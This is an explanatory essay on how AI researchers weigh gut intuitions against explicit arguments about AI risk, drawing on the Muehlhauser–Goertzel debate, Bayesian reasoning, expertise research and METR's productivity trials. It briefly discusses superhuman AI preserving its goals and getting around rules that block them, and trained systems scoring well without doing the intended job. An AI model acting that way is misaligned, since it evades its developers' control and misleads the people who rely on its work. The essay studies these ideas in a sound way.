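# When researchers' intuitions and explicit arguments disagree about AI futures

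## How an intuition and an argument can disagree

People who try to predict what artificial intelligence will do, or to make it safe, use both intuitions and explicit arguments. An intuition, or gut feeling, is a judgment that its holder cannot fully trace to stated reasons. An explicit argument is a set of stated premises and steps, or a stated model, from which a conclusion follows. The two usually agree. When they disagree, researchers in many fields can run an experiment. But nobody can yet observe what happens to a world full of machines more capable than people, so researchers studying AI futures have to decide how much weight to give an intuition they cannot justify when it conflicts with an argument in which they can find no flaw.

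Much of the dispute concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

### The exchange of 2012

In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Ben Goertzel began a written debate. Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit studying the safety of AGI. Goertzel chaired Novamente, a company trying to build AGI, and was working on a design called OpenCog. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) begins from what Muehlhauser took to be common ground: AGI would probably arrive this century, it was a potential existential risk, and a good outcome would take careful effort.

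Goertzel and the Singularity Institute disagreed about how likely the bad outcome was. Goertzel called the Institute's central belief the "Scary Idea". His essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) defines it roughly as the belief that anyone who succeeds in building advanced AGI will very probably bring the human race to an involuntary end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made one argument that supports this belief. He argued that an agent would benefit from certain intermediate goals, such as preserving its current final goals, across a "wide range" of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

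Goertzel accepted that such goals would be useful to many agents, but not that many agents would therefore pursue them. Muehlhauser defended the inference by arguing that an intelligent system makes plans instead of following fixed rules, and that a superhuman one would get around any rule that blocked its goals. Goertzel replied that the phrase "wide range" was too weak to show what the AGIs people actually build would probably do. If Bostrom had written "nearly all feasible" goals, Goertzel would have been more willing to accept that the conclusion followed from the premise, but he would then have rejected the premise. On 1 May Muehlhauser wrote that the debate had reached diminishing returns, pointed readers to two papers, and gave Goertzel the last word.

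At the end of *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel stepped back from the dispute and said that "the puppet-master of intuition" was pulling the strings of reason. In his view, Muehlhauser's colleagues felt sure of the Scary Idea but could argue only that superhuman AGI might plausibly kill everyone. He saw the same gap in his own position. He felt strongly that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could argue only that both seemed plausible.

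Goertzel's view had hardly changed thirteen years later. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his 2025 reply to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he grants that nobody can be certain AGI will not cause human extinction. But he still objects to going from "might" to "almost certainly will", and still expects a well-raised AGI to treat people well. The system he is now building is called Hyperon, and he expects AGI in about 2029.

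### Wei Dai's question

Wei Dai took up Goertzel's remark in *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 10 May 2012. He asked what two groups of people should do in such a case: the participants, who have strong intuitions, and the bystanders, who may have none. He guessed that bystanders already respond sensibly without noticing it, by estimating how reliable each side's intuitions are and settling on a mixture of the two positions weighted by those estimates. Their estimates might draw on the mental process that probably produced an intuition, how many people share it, and how often its holder's earlier intuitions came true.

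Suppose one side puts the chance of disaster at 80% and the other at 4%, and a bystander trusts the second side three times as much. Weighting the estimates by a quarter and three quarters gives 20% plus 3%, or 23%. If the bystander instead trusts the first side three times as much, the result is 61%. The result depends mostly on how reliable the bystander thinks each side is, which is why Wei Dai wanted participants to explain where their intuitions came from as well as give arguments. He also suggested that participants facing an important decision pretend to be bystanders and act on "reliability-adjusted" intuitions instead of their raw ones. He offered these ideas tentatively and ended by asking whether this was a good idea.

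Readers immediately applied the track-record test to Goertzel. One cited his account of running an AGI company with more than 100 employees during the dot-com boom, which he believed had been close to success when the bubble burst. The reader thought it unrealistic that anyone had been near human-level AI in 2001, and counted the episode against him. This is a fair use of a track record, but it is weak evidence because it is a single miss and concerns how soon AGI will come, not whether a well-raised AGI would be kind.

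Another reader asked whether anyone could justify, without relying on intuition, the belief that ordinary arithmetic contains no contradiction. The reply was that this intuition has a good deal of support. Mathematicians have spent a very long time proving theorems from the axioms without finding a contradiction, and almost everyone who has thought hard about the question believes there is none. Far fewer people had thought about AGI, and they had not reached agreement.

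Bystanders also need to know what the intuitions are, and some in this case did not. One popular comment on the debate wrongly attributed to Goertzel the view that any AGI would end up friendly to humans.

The percentages in the example above are credences. A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts its account of disagreement with three options, which are believing a claim, disbelieving it or suspending judgment, and credences allow finer distinctions than these. A person can hold a credence without having calculated anything. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in The Diary Of CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025) that he often gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe people out, and added that the figure was "just gut". He gave a reason for thinking it no higher, which was that people are still the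 ones making these systems and are fairly ingenious, but he didn't derive the numbers from it.

### Forms of the conflict

Sometimes a person accepts an argument but goes on as if it were false. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before it was published in 2019. The book argues that AI systems whose behaviour departs from human intentions could endanger humanity. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Bengio recalled that he understood the case "intellectually" but had not digested what it meant for him and his career. He carried on with his research and continued to feel good about it. The example is imperfect because Bengio also had an explicit reason for carrying on. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, which left plenty of time.

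People can also be sure of a conclusion but have little to support it. Goertzel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, and by that definition a machine could be highly intelligent while working to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He nevertheless felt that the goal was stupid, "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and doubted that a superintelligence would hold it. Muehlhauser said that he did not know what the phrase meant. He replied that the goal was stupid by human standards, and that people would intuitively find it stupid even if those standards had no bearing on what another kind of mind might want.

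Two people's intuitions can also clash while both believe they are trading arguments. In *Intuitive differences* (2009), Kaj Sotala described a quarrel with a friend that kept repeating itself until he noticed the different intuitions behind it. He assumed that people can eventually find a good general model of almost anything, and that fitting it to special cases is then routine. His friend assumed that some things are too complex for this, so each special case takes nearly as much effort as the original model.

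Each assumption had grown out of hundreds of experiences that the person holding it had mostly forgotten, rather than any particular fact. Sotala guessed that writing out the evidence for just one of the assumptions would fill a hundred pages. He drew on mathematics and computer science, and she drew on medicine and biology. They couldn't decide whose background was the better guide without first knowing how well general models apply to messy subjects, which was the point in dispute.

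When a disagreement matters too much to leave alone, Sotala proposed that each person first lower their confidence, since the other has also spent years arriving at a view. They should then spend weeks gathering evidence for each side, considering each case from both perspectives and exchanging written notes. One commenter found the account too optimistic and doubted that people form sound intuitions from scattered experiences. Sotala conceded that an intuition might begin with a couple of observations and grow mostly by confirmation bias, the habit of noticing whatever fits, and that it would still be hard to change.

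In all of these cases, it matters how long an intuition has had to form. In *Two Guts*, Chana Messinger distinguishes the "snap gut", a first reaction, from the "reflective gut", the feeling that remains after a person has had time to take everything in. When she heard people advise one another to trust their gut, she thought the advice insane because she assumed they meant the snap gut. She later realized that at least some of them meant the reflective gut, which may depend heavily on explicit reasoning that the person did earlier and no longer has in mind.

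Bengio's response to ChatGPT shows an intuition giving way to an argument. He first looked for its failures and found some. Over the next month or two, he grew more impressed by its command of language, and by August 2023 he had 90% credence that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

### Forecasts and alignment proposals

Goertzel's belief about OpenCog combined two claims. The first, that the system could reach human-level intelligence, is a forecast. The second, that people could make it benevolent by raising it well, is the core of an alignment proposal, a plan for making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A person may have a gut feeling about either claim, but the consequences of being wrong differ.

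A forecaster who is wrong can revise the forecast, and others learn from the error how far to trust the next one. People who judge an alignment proposal have to decide whether to rely on it. If they reject a sound plan, they lose time and perhaps some of the technology's benefits, but if they rely on an unsound one for a powerful enough system, they may not get a second attempt. Bengio makes this point, writing that scientists are used to running many experiments before drawing a conclusion, but that here they cannot wait until someone has done irreversible damage.

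A researcher can think a plan will very probably work and still be right not to rely on it. Suppose that relying on a plan that fails would be 100 times as bad as holding back. Relying on it then makes sense only if the researcher thinks the chance of failure is below 1%. Someone who intuitively puts that chance at 5% should hold back, even without an argument to show the plan's designers.

The ratio of 100 to 1 is open to dispute. Goertzel argues that fear of AGI could drive its development underground, to the least scrupulous developers, or put a small elite in control of it. If he is right, holding back could also do serious harm. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the threshold rises to 10%, and the researcher's 5% is no longer high enough to be a reason against going ahead.

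Physicists met the same difficulty in 1939. In a passage that Bengio quotes, Leo Szilard recalled that Enrico Fermi saw perhaps a 10% possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi was cautious about what to assert and thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down. Szilard, whose caution was about what to do, thought it was conservative to assume that the reaction would happen and take every precaution.

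At the end of the 2012 exchange, Goertzel said that democratic societies apply yet another standard. A rough intuition is often enough to start a project, even a large one, but stopping other people's work takes either an ironclad argument or a great deal of public hysteria. He concluded that his intuitions would be enough to get OpenCog built and that Muehlhauser's would not be enough to stop it. This may be right as an account of politics, but it is a flawed way to weigh risks because it puts the burden of proof on whoever objects, however large the possible harm.

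### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard method for changing a credence in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds: a credence of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, one chance that the claim is true for every four that it is false. The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the evidence turns up when the claim is true than when it is false. The rule is a single multiplication:

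new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result is three times as common among the sick. Multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives 3 to 4, or a credence of about 43% that a patient who tests positive is sick. Counting patients gives the same answer, since out of 100 patients, 18 of the 20 sick ones and 24 of the 80 healthy ones test positive, and 18 out of 42 is about 43%. A patient who tests positive is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

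An intuition can take the place of the test result. The likelihood ratio is then how much more often a person would have the feeling if the claim were true than if it were false. Muehlhauser's reply about Mickey Mouse in effect puts Goertzel's ratio at 1, because Goertzel would find the goal stupid whether or not a superintelligence could hold it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. For his feeling to count as evidence, Goertzel would need some reason to think that goals he finds stupid are rarer among very intelligent minds than goals he doesn't.

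## When an intuition counts as evidence

To apply Bayes' rule to an intuition, a person needs to roughly estimate its likelihood ratio, which requires some idea of how closely intuitions of that kind follow the truth. Philosophers have asked whether an intuition gives its holder any reason for belief, and psychologists have asked whose intuitions turn out to be right and in what kinds of work.

### Seemings

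Many philosophers think of an intuition as a seeming, a conscious state in which a claim strikes a person as true. George Bealer's example is one of De Morgan's laws of logic, which often seems neither true nor false on first reading but seems true after a moment's thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) uses the Müller-Lyer illusion to show how a seeming differs from a belief. Two lines of equal length end in arrowheads pointing opposite ways, and one still looks longer to someone who has measured both and believes they are equal.

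George Bealer and Michael Huemer hold that seemings justify beliefs. On Huemer's view, if a claim seems true to a person, that gives the person some prima facie justification for believing it, which lasts until something defeats it. Evidence that the claim is false can defeat the justification, and so can a good reason to think the feeling comes from an unreliable source.

A researcher who feels sure that advanced AI will be safe therefore has some reason to think so, and so does a colleague who feels sure that it will be a disaster. The likelihood ratio could be 1.01 or 100 in either case, and the principle gives no grounds for favouring either researcher. It doesn't help that a feeling persists after a long look at the opposing argument, because illusions can persist in the same way. The two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after you measure them and find that they are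 the same length.

Some philosophers deny that intuitions are the evidence even in philosophy. Ichikawa (2015), in *Intuitive Evidence and Experimental Philosophy*, imagines a chess game in which White can give checkmate in one move. Bullwinkle, a weak player who knows the rules, is wearing a blindfold. When it slips, he sees every piece but doesn't notice the mate. Ichikawa argues that Bullwinkle now has conclusive evidence that White can win, although he has no intuition about it. If he later improves and sees the winning move immediately, he has become better at reasoning but has gained no new evidence.

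This is persuasive for questions that reasoning alone can settle. But intuitions have another use, which Ichikawa allows. Suppose a grandmaster glances at the board and tells Bullwinkle that White has a win somewhere. He should believe her even if neither of them can yet find the move, because her feelings about such positions have usually been right. Her intuition is evidence for him in the way that a thermometer reading is. A bystander would have to use AI researchers' intuitions in the same way, and would therefore need some reason to think those intuitions are reliable.

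### Checking an intuition

Robert Cummins argued in 1998 that philosophers have no reason to trust their intuitions because they cannot check them independently. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his critics could fairly ask whether the telescope had produced them. Cummins thought the right response was to point the telescope at things of known size and shape and see what distortions it introduced. Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* explains why Cummins thought nobody could do the same for intuitions about knowledge or justice. This check would require a list of right answers that did not come from intuition. A finished theory of the subject could supply the list, but anyone who had that theory would no longer need the intuitions.

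The usual reply is that perception and memory would fail the same test. An optician relies on her own eyesight to check a patient's, and anyone who has checked hers relied on their own. Brian Weatherson has pointed out that the senses can at least check one another, as when a person touches what they see. Irikefe answers that nothing independent confirms the reliability of touch either. If every source of belief needed independent confirmation, nobody would be justified in believing anything.

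The reply succeeds against Cummins's strongest conclusion, that uncheckable intuitions are worthless. But it does not show that any particular intuition is reliable, and a forecaster needs to know whether it is. People have long experience of seeing a step, putting a foot on it and finding it there, but nobody has comparable experience of predicting how superhuman machines behave.

Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues thought that Cummins had given up too early. They proposed "extrapolative calibration", which means testing a source where the answers are available and extending the result to cases where they are not. They doubted that philosophers yet had a fruitful way to do this, but Irikefe argues that philosophers do have one. Galileo had to extrapolate in the same way, because he could test his telescope on towers but not on the moon. Opponents such as Martin Horky objected that it might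 behave differently when aimed at the heavens. Similarly, anyone can compare an AI researcher's past hunches about existing systems with what those systems went on to do, but people can still disagree about whether a good record on existing systems is a guide to machines more capable than people.

### Debunking

An intuition can also count for less as evidence when someone finds out where it came from. To make a debunking argument is to claim that a feeling has a cause unconnected with the truth, so that its holder would have had it even if it were false. Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that physicists have to assume physical facts to explain their observations, but nobody has to assume moral facts to explain why people find an act wrong, because their upbringing and psychology are explanation enough. Sharon Street made a related argument that evolution could have favoured some moral feelings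 because they helped people survive, whether or not they were true.

A well-known weakness of Harman's argument is its principle that, beyond their own experiences, people may believe only what helps explain those experiences. The principle itself does not help explain anyone's experiences, so by its own standard nobody should believe it. A more modest debunking argument avoids this problem because it relies only on the likelihood ratio.

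Suppose that 40 out of 100 people would feel alarmed about AI if it were dangerous, and 10 if it were safe. The likelihood ratio is 4. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous, and then learns that a randomly chosen person feels alarmed, should raise that estimate to 50%. Now suppose that a popular film has alarmed half of the people who would otherwise have stayed calm, whether or not AI is dangerous. Then 70 out of 100 people would feel alarmed if AI were dangerous, and 55 if it were safe. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.3, and the estimate should rise only to 24%.

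The same calculation can be applied to feelings of calm. Bengio felt good about his research after reading Russell's book, but that feeling could have come from a wish to keep doing the work, whether or not it was safe. Almost anyone's feelings about AI could have a suspicious cause like this, so naming one proves little. A better test is to check whether people who were never exposed to the supposed cause feel the same way. If researchers who have never seen the film are just as alarmed as those who have, the film explains little of the alarm. A successful debunking removes only the support the intuition gave the claim, leaving the claim as probable as the other evidence makes it.

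### Skilled intuition

The philosophers' debate is mostly about claims such as "torturing a sentient being for fun is wrong", which no future event will confirm or refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats the hunches of experienced nurses, firefighters and chess players as a separate kind of mental state. The difference matters because practical success is poor evidence of theoretical accuracy. Feltz and Bishop, in *The Proper Role of Intuitions in Epistemology*, note that most people have roughly Aristotelian intuitions about how objects move, while some people trained in physics have Newtonian ones. Both groups can catch a ball and drive through traffic, although the Newtonian intuitions are much more accurate.

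Some intuitions about AI concern questions that are close to philosophical, such as whether a superintelligence could pursue a goal that people find stupid. Others concern practical questions, such as whether a certain model will pass a certain test next spring, and practice might help with those.

The best-known account of when practice does help came from two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgments went wrong, and Gary Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuitions were good. In 2009 Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that skilled intuition depends on two conditions:

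- The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, which are signs that reliably go with what happens next.
- The person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Klein's studies of fireground commanders show what happens when both conditions hold. Most commanders under pressure considered a single plan, rather than comparing two as Klein had expected. They imagined carrying it out to check whether it would work, and changed or replaced it only if they found a fault. Their first plan was usually good, because a burning building gives signs before it collapses and they had spent more than a decade learning them. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could also tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers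 identified the cues by questioning the nurses about particular cases, and some of these cues were not yet in the medical literature.

A stock picker may have just as much experience and feel just as sure. But if public information showed that a share was about to rise, other traders would already have bought it and pushed up the price. So a stock picker can learn almost nothing about which shares will rise, even over a long career. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasts in the same category.

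Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

None of these people could have judged their own skill by how confident they felt. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and was sure he knew who would do well. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost useless, yet he felt just as certain about each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often reflects how consistent a person's information is, and weak information can be very consistent. Ben Goertzel and the staff of the Singularity Institute each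 felt strongly about what AGI would do, but by this account a bystander could learn very little from the strength of their feelings.

Skill can also be narrow. Auditors are good at checking accounts receivable but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. The danger is that neither the expert nor the audience can easily tell where the skill ends.

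In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a clear consensus among psychologists since the 1990s that expert judgment is real but develops only under particular conditions.

### Experts against simple rules

When an expert's intuition and a formula give different predictions, the formula is usually at least as accurate. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of the two, most of them involving clinical psychologists. Simple statistical rules predicted outcomes such as academic success and violent behaviour more accurately than the experts in almost every case, although the experts had more information. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and neither in the other 65.

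Much of the advantage comes from consistency. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from their scores on a personality test. He then built a formula to imitate each clinician and tested both on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They contained no extra knowledge, but they always gave the same answer for the same scores, while the clinicians sometimes gave different ones.

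Meehl allowed an exception, which psychologists call the broken-leg case. Suppose a formula correctly gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema one evening. An observer who knows that he broke his leg that morning should ignore the formula, because it leaves out a decisive fact whose effect is obvious. Experts who override a formula often believe they have such a fact, but if they were usually right, Grove and colleagues would have found more than 8 studies in the experts' favour.

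These results favor explicit arguments about AI over gut feelings less strongly than they may seem to. Meehl's rules came from many past cases with known outcomes. Kahneman and Klein say that a useful rule needs a body of similar cases, a reliable measure of success and conditions that are unlikely to change. An argument that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone has none of these, and neither does an argument that it will not. Both arguments are explicit, but nobody has fitted either to data. The research on rules is more relevant to questions such as how fast AI test scores will rise, where researchers have past cases to fit.

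### A trial with software developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation METR tested developers' intuitions about how AI affects the time their work takes. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task, and they recorded how long they spent. Most of those using AI chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading tools at the time.

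| | Expected or measured effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast (34 people) | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast (54 people) | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers forecast fairly well how long each task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be a perfect relation and 0 none. But they were wrong about the difference AI made. Kahneman and Klein's second condition probably explains why. Developers learn how long a task took when they finish it, and after years of this they can estimate the next one. But nobody does the same task twice from scratch, once with AI and once without, so daily work gives no feedback on how much time AI saves.

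The machine-learning experts did even worse, though they knew the design of the study and could earn money for accuracy. This is direct evidence against the intuitions of AI experts, but it comes from a single question about an unusual setting. The projects were large and old, the developers knew them very well, and Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for other work or later models. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that citing the result even three months later would be a mistake. He had also withheld some tasks from the study because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

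That habit made METR's follow-up experiment, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, unreliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers were now refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and that 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks for the same reason. In the raw results, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but the margins of error for both groups included a small slowdown. METR thinks that AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year before, but that the experiment is very weak evidence of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers,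 using assumptions that deliberately favoured a large effect, and estimated a speed-up of 20%.

People's own estimates are far higher. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The survey also asked how much AI increased the value of their work, a measure that is harder to inflate with quick but unimportant jobs. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's staff gave the lowest figures of any group, possibly because they remembered the 2025 trial. Seven people claimed gains in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

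More recent measurements suggest that AI now helps a lot. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

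METR also spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

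Developers who feel faster with AI today are probably right, but developers in early 2025 felt the same way when AI was slowing them down. Because the feeling occurs in both situations, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the case that AI now saves time has to rest on measurements.

### What AI researchers could have learned to judge

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to particular judgments, so it makes little sense to ask whether AI researchers in general have good intuitions. A researcher's hunch about whether a small training run will work may well reflect real skill, because small runs quickly produce a score and an active researcher may see hundreds of them. The conditions are less fully met for the largest runs, which are rare and expensive and may behave differently from small ones. They are even less fully met if "work" means that the finished model will do what people want,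 because a training score comes back within days but bad behavior may not appear until many people have used the model.

Whether AI systems will reach top scores on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, within a year is a harder question. Researchers do get clear answers, but only a few each year and long after they made the guess. The environment also changes, so an intuition formed when progress was slow will mislead researchers when progress is fast, and vice versa. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports on both trends in its title. Faster change and poorer measurement each make this intuition harder to train.

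A simple way to forecast scores is to extend the past trend. Grove's results suggest starting with that forecast and departing from it only for a specific fact that the trend doesn't account for and that clearly changes the outcome. A researcher who feels that progress is about to stall or speed up sharply should be able to name the cause.

Neither condition holds for the question of whether superhuman AI would be dangerous. Nobody has seen such a system, so nobody has been able to check a guess about one. A researcher with thirty years of experience has had no more feedback on this question than a newcomer. Even real experts can misjudge cases unlike those they learned from. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding. These limits apply equally to Goertzel's feeling that a well-raised AGI would be kind and to the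 opposite feeling at the Singularity Institute.

Some parts of such a feeling may still be well founded. An engineer may be alarmed partly because she has often watched trained systems find ways to score well without doing the intended job. Another may be calm because he has often watched frightening faults turn out to be easy to fix. Both have had real feedback on those narrower points. If they can separate those points from the rest of the feeling, other people can check them and then argue about whether they would still hold for a much more capable system, as Horky argued about the moon.

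A bystander who finds that an engineer's alarm has no basis in training should give it a likelihood ratio near 1, rather than conclude that it is wrong. The chance of disaster then stays about where the other evidence put it, which may already be high enough to justify precautions.

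## Refusing an argument in which no flaw can be found

An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are. Nobody can consistently accept every premise of a valid argument and deny its conclusion, so someone inclined to do both has to reject a premise or accept the conclusion. A person who is surer that the conclusion is false than that the premises are all true can infer that at least one premise is false, without knowing which. Philosophers have mostly debated this move in connection with scepticism, the view that nobody knows anything about the world outside their own mind. People can respond in the same way to a careful argument that AI will transform or destroy human society if they do not believe its conclusion.

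### Moore's hands

The move is most closely associated with the philosopher G. E. Moore. In *Proof of an External World*, Moore (1962) said he could prove that things exist outside the mind. He held up one hand and said "Here is one hand", then the other, saying "and here is another". He argued that this was a rigorous proof because the premise differed from the conclusion, he knew the premise to be true, and the conclusion followed. He added that people accept such proofs all the time. For example, if two readers disagree about whether a page contains three misprints, one of them can settle it by pointing to each misprint.

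Moore admitted that he could not prove his premise. That would have required proving that he was not dreaming, and he could not even list all his evidence that he was awake. But he thought people know many things they cannot prove.

He treated Bertrand Russell's case for scepticism in the same way. Russell held that nobody can be certain that the thing in front of them is a pencil, and Moore found four assumptions behind this:

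- People do not know immediately that it is a pencil.
- It does not follow logically from anything they do know immediately.
- The belief must therefore rest on an argument from analogy or past experience.
- Nothing that rests on such an argument is certain.

Moore accepted the first three of the four assumptions and rejected the last, but he was more certain that he knew the object was a pencil than he was of any of the four. He ended by asking how on earth anyone could decide which of two things it is rational to be more certain of.

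Being surer of a claim at first glance is not enough to justify keeping it when an argument contradicts it. Most people are initially surer that whole numbers outnumber even numbers than they are of any technical definition of "more" for infinite collections. Mathematicians say two collections are the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. Every whole number pairs with its double, so by this definition there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. People who think it through usually keep the definition and give up the claim that seemed obvious.

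Refusing a conclusion also commits a person to at least a certain amount of doubt about the premises. Suppose a valid argument has four premises and someone gives its conclusion a credence of 1%. Their doubts about the premises must then add up to at least 99%, or about 25% each if spread evenly. Someone who thinks each premise is 95% probable has to give the conclusion at least 80%. So a person can refuse such an argument without finding the flaw, but they cannot still consider every premise very likely.

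In *Elusive knowledge*, Lewis (1996) called claims like Moore's "Moorean facts", meaning things people know better than they know the premises of any philosophical argument against them. His example was the claim that people know a lot. The sceptic objects that knowing something seems to require ruling out every way of being wrong, and nobody can rule out the possibility that there are hallucinogens in the tap water.

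Lewis refused the sceptic's conclusion but looked for the flaw in the argument. He proposed that people know something when their evidence rules out every possibility in which it is false, except those they are properly ignoring. In daily life, they can properly ignore the possibility that their water is drugged. Once a philosopher has raised that possibility, they may no longer be able to properly ignore it, so the sceptic's argument might be flawless during a philosophy seminar but fail outside it.

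### When no flaw turns up

When someone finds no flaw in an argument, either the argument has none or they missed it. A pupil who sees a "proof" that 1 equals 2 and cannot find the line that divides by zero should conclude that they missed something.

How much a failed search for a flaw should count in an argument's favor depends on how good the reader is at finding flaws. Suppose a reader finds the flaw in 70 out of 100 bad arguments, and wrongly thinks they have found one in 10 out of 100 good arguments. The reader finds nothing wrong with the other 90 good arguments and 30 bad ones, so a failed search is three times as likely if the argument is good (a likelihood ratio of 3). It should raise a credence of 1% that the argument is good to about 3%, and a credence of 50% to 75%. For someone who cannot tell good arguments from bad ones in the subject, the ratio is 1, and a failed search should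 not change their credence.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly examined refusals like Moore's in his 2005 paper *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?* He writes in his summary of the paper in *Online Papers* that philosophers often appeal to Moorean facts but had given the idea little scrutiny. His basic rule is to keep a common-sense claim when that is more reasonable than accepting all of the sceptic's premises together. He called the rule close to trivial, and it doesn't specify which option is more reasonable.

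To answer that, Kelly pointed out that philosophers sometimes abandon a general principle because it conflicts with their judgment about one convincing counterexample. The sceptic relies on a general principle about knowledge or evidence, and anyone who keeps that principle has to give up a huge number of particular judgments, such as "I know there is a table in front of me". Kelly reasoned that if one case can be enough to defeat a principle, this many should certainly defeat the sceptic's.

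Someone who calls a belief a Moorean fact may be predicting that nobody will ever produce a good enough argument against it, or may be adopting a policy of keeping the belief whatever anyone produces. An engineer who declines to study another design for a perpetual-motion machine is making a prediction, and has good grounds for it because all the earlier designs failed. If one of these machines ran for a year in a sealed laboratory, she would want to know how. A colleague who would dismiss even that machine is following a policy, and is being dogmatic.

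Kelly has defended replies like Moore's against the charge of dogmatism. He has also proposed that following an argument where it leads requires a "modalized" kind of reasonableness, which depends on how a person would respond in other possible situations as well as the actual one. By this standard, the engineer can follow arguments where they lead and still ignore most of the designs she receives.

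People can also become dogmatic without deciding to. Kelly describes an experimental finding that people who disagree on a question, such as whether the death penalty deters crime, tend to become more confident of their original views after seeing the same mixed evidence. If people look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike, they will find more flaws there, and each refusal will seem justified at the time.

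### Rinard's reply

Many of Moore's defenders think that science can overturn common sense but philosophy cannot. William Lycan wrote that philosophy can only "throw spitballs". Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, argues that this position is unstable:

1. Scientific arguments sometimes give people good reason to abandon a common-sense belief.
2. If scientific arguments can do this, purely philosophical ones can do it too.
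3. So a purely philosophical argument could give people good reason to abandon a common-sense belief.

Rinard's opponents usually reject the second premise because scientists, unlike philosophers, can appeal to observations. She replies that observations alone are never enough, since a scientific argument against common sense also needs a philosophical assumption. If the argument succeeds, that assumption must deserve more trust than the common-sense belief it helps to overturn. Other philosophical assumptions might deserve as much trust, and someone could build an argument against common sense from those alone.

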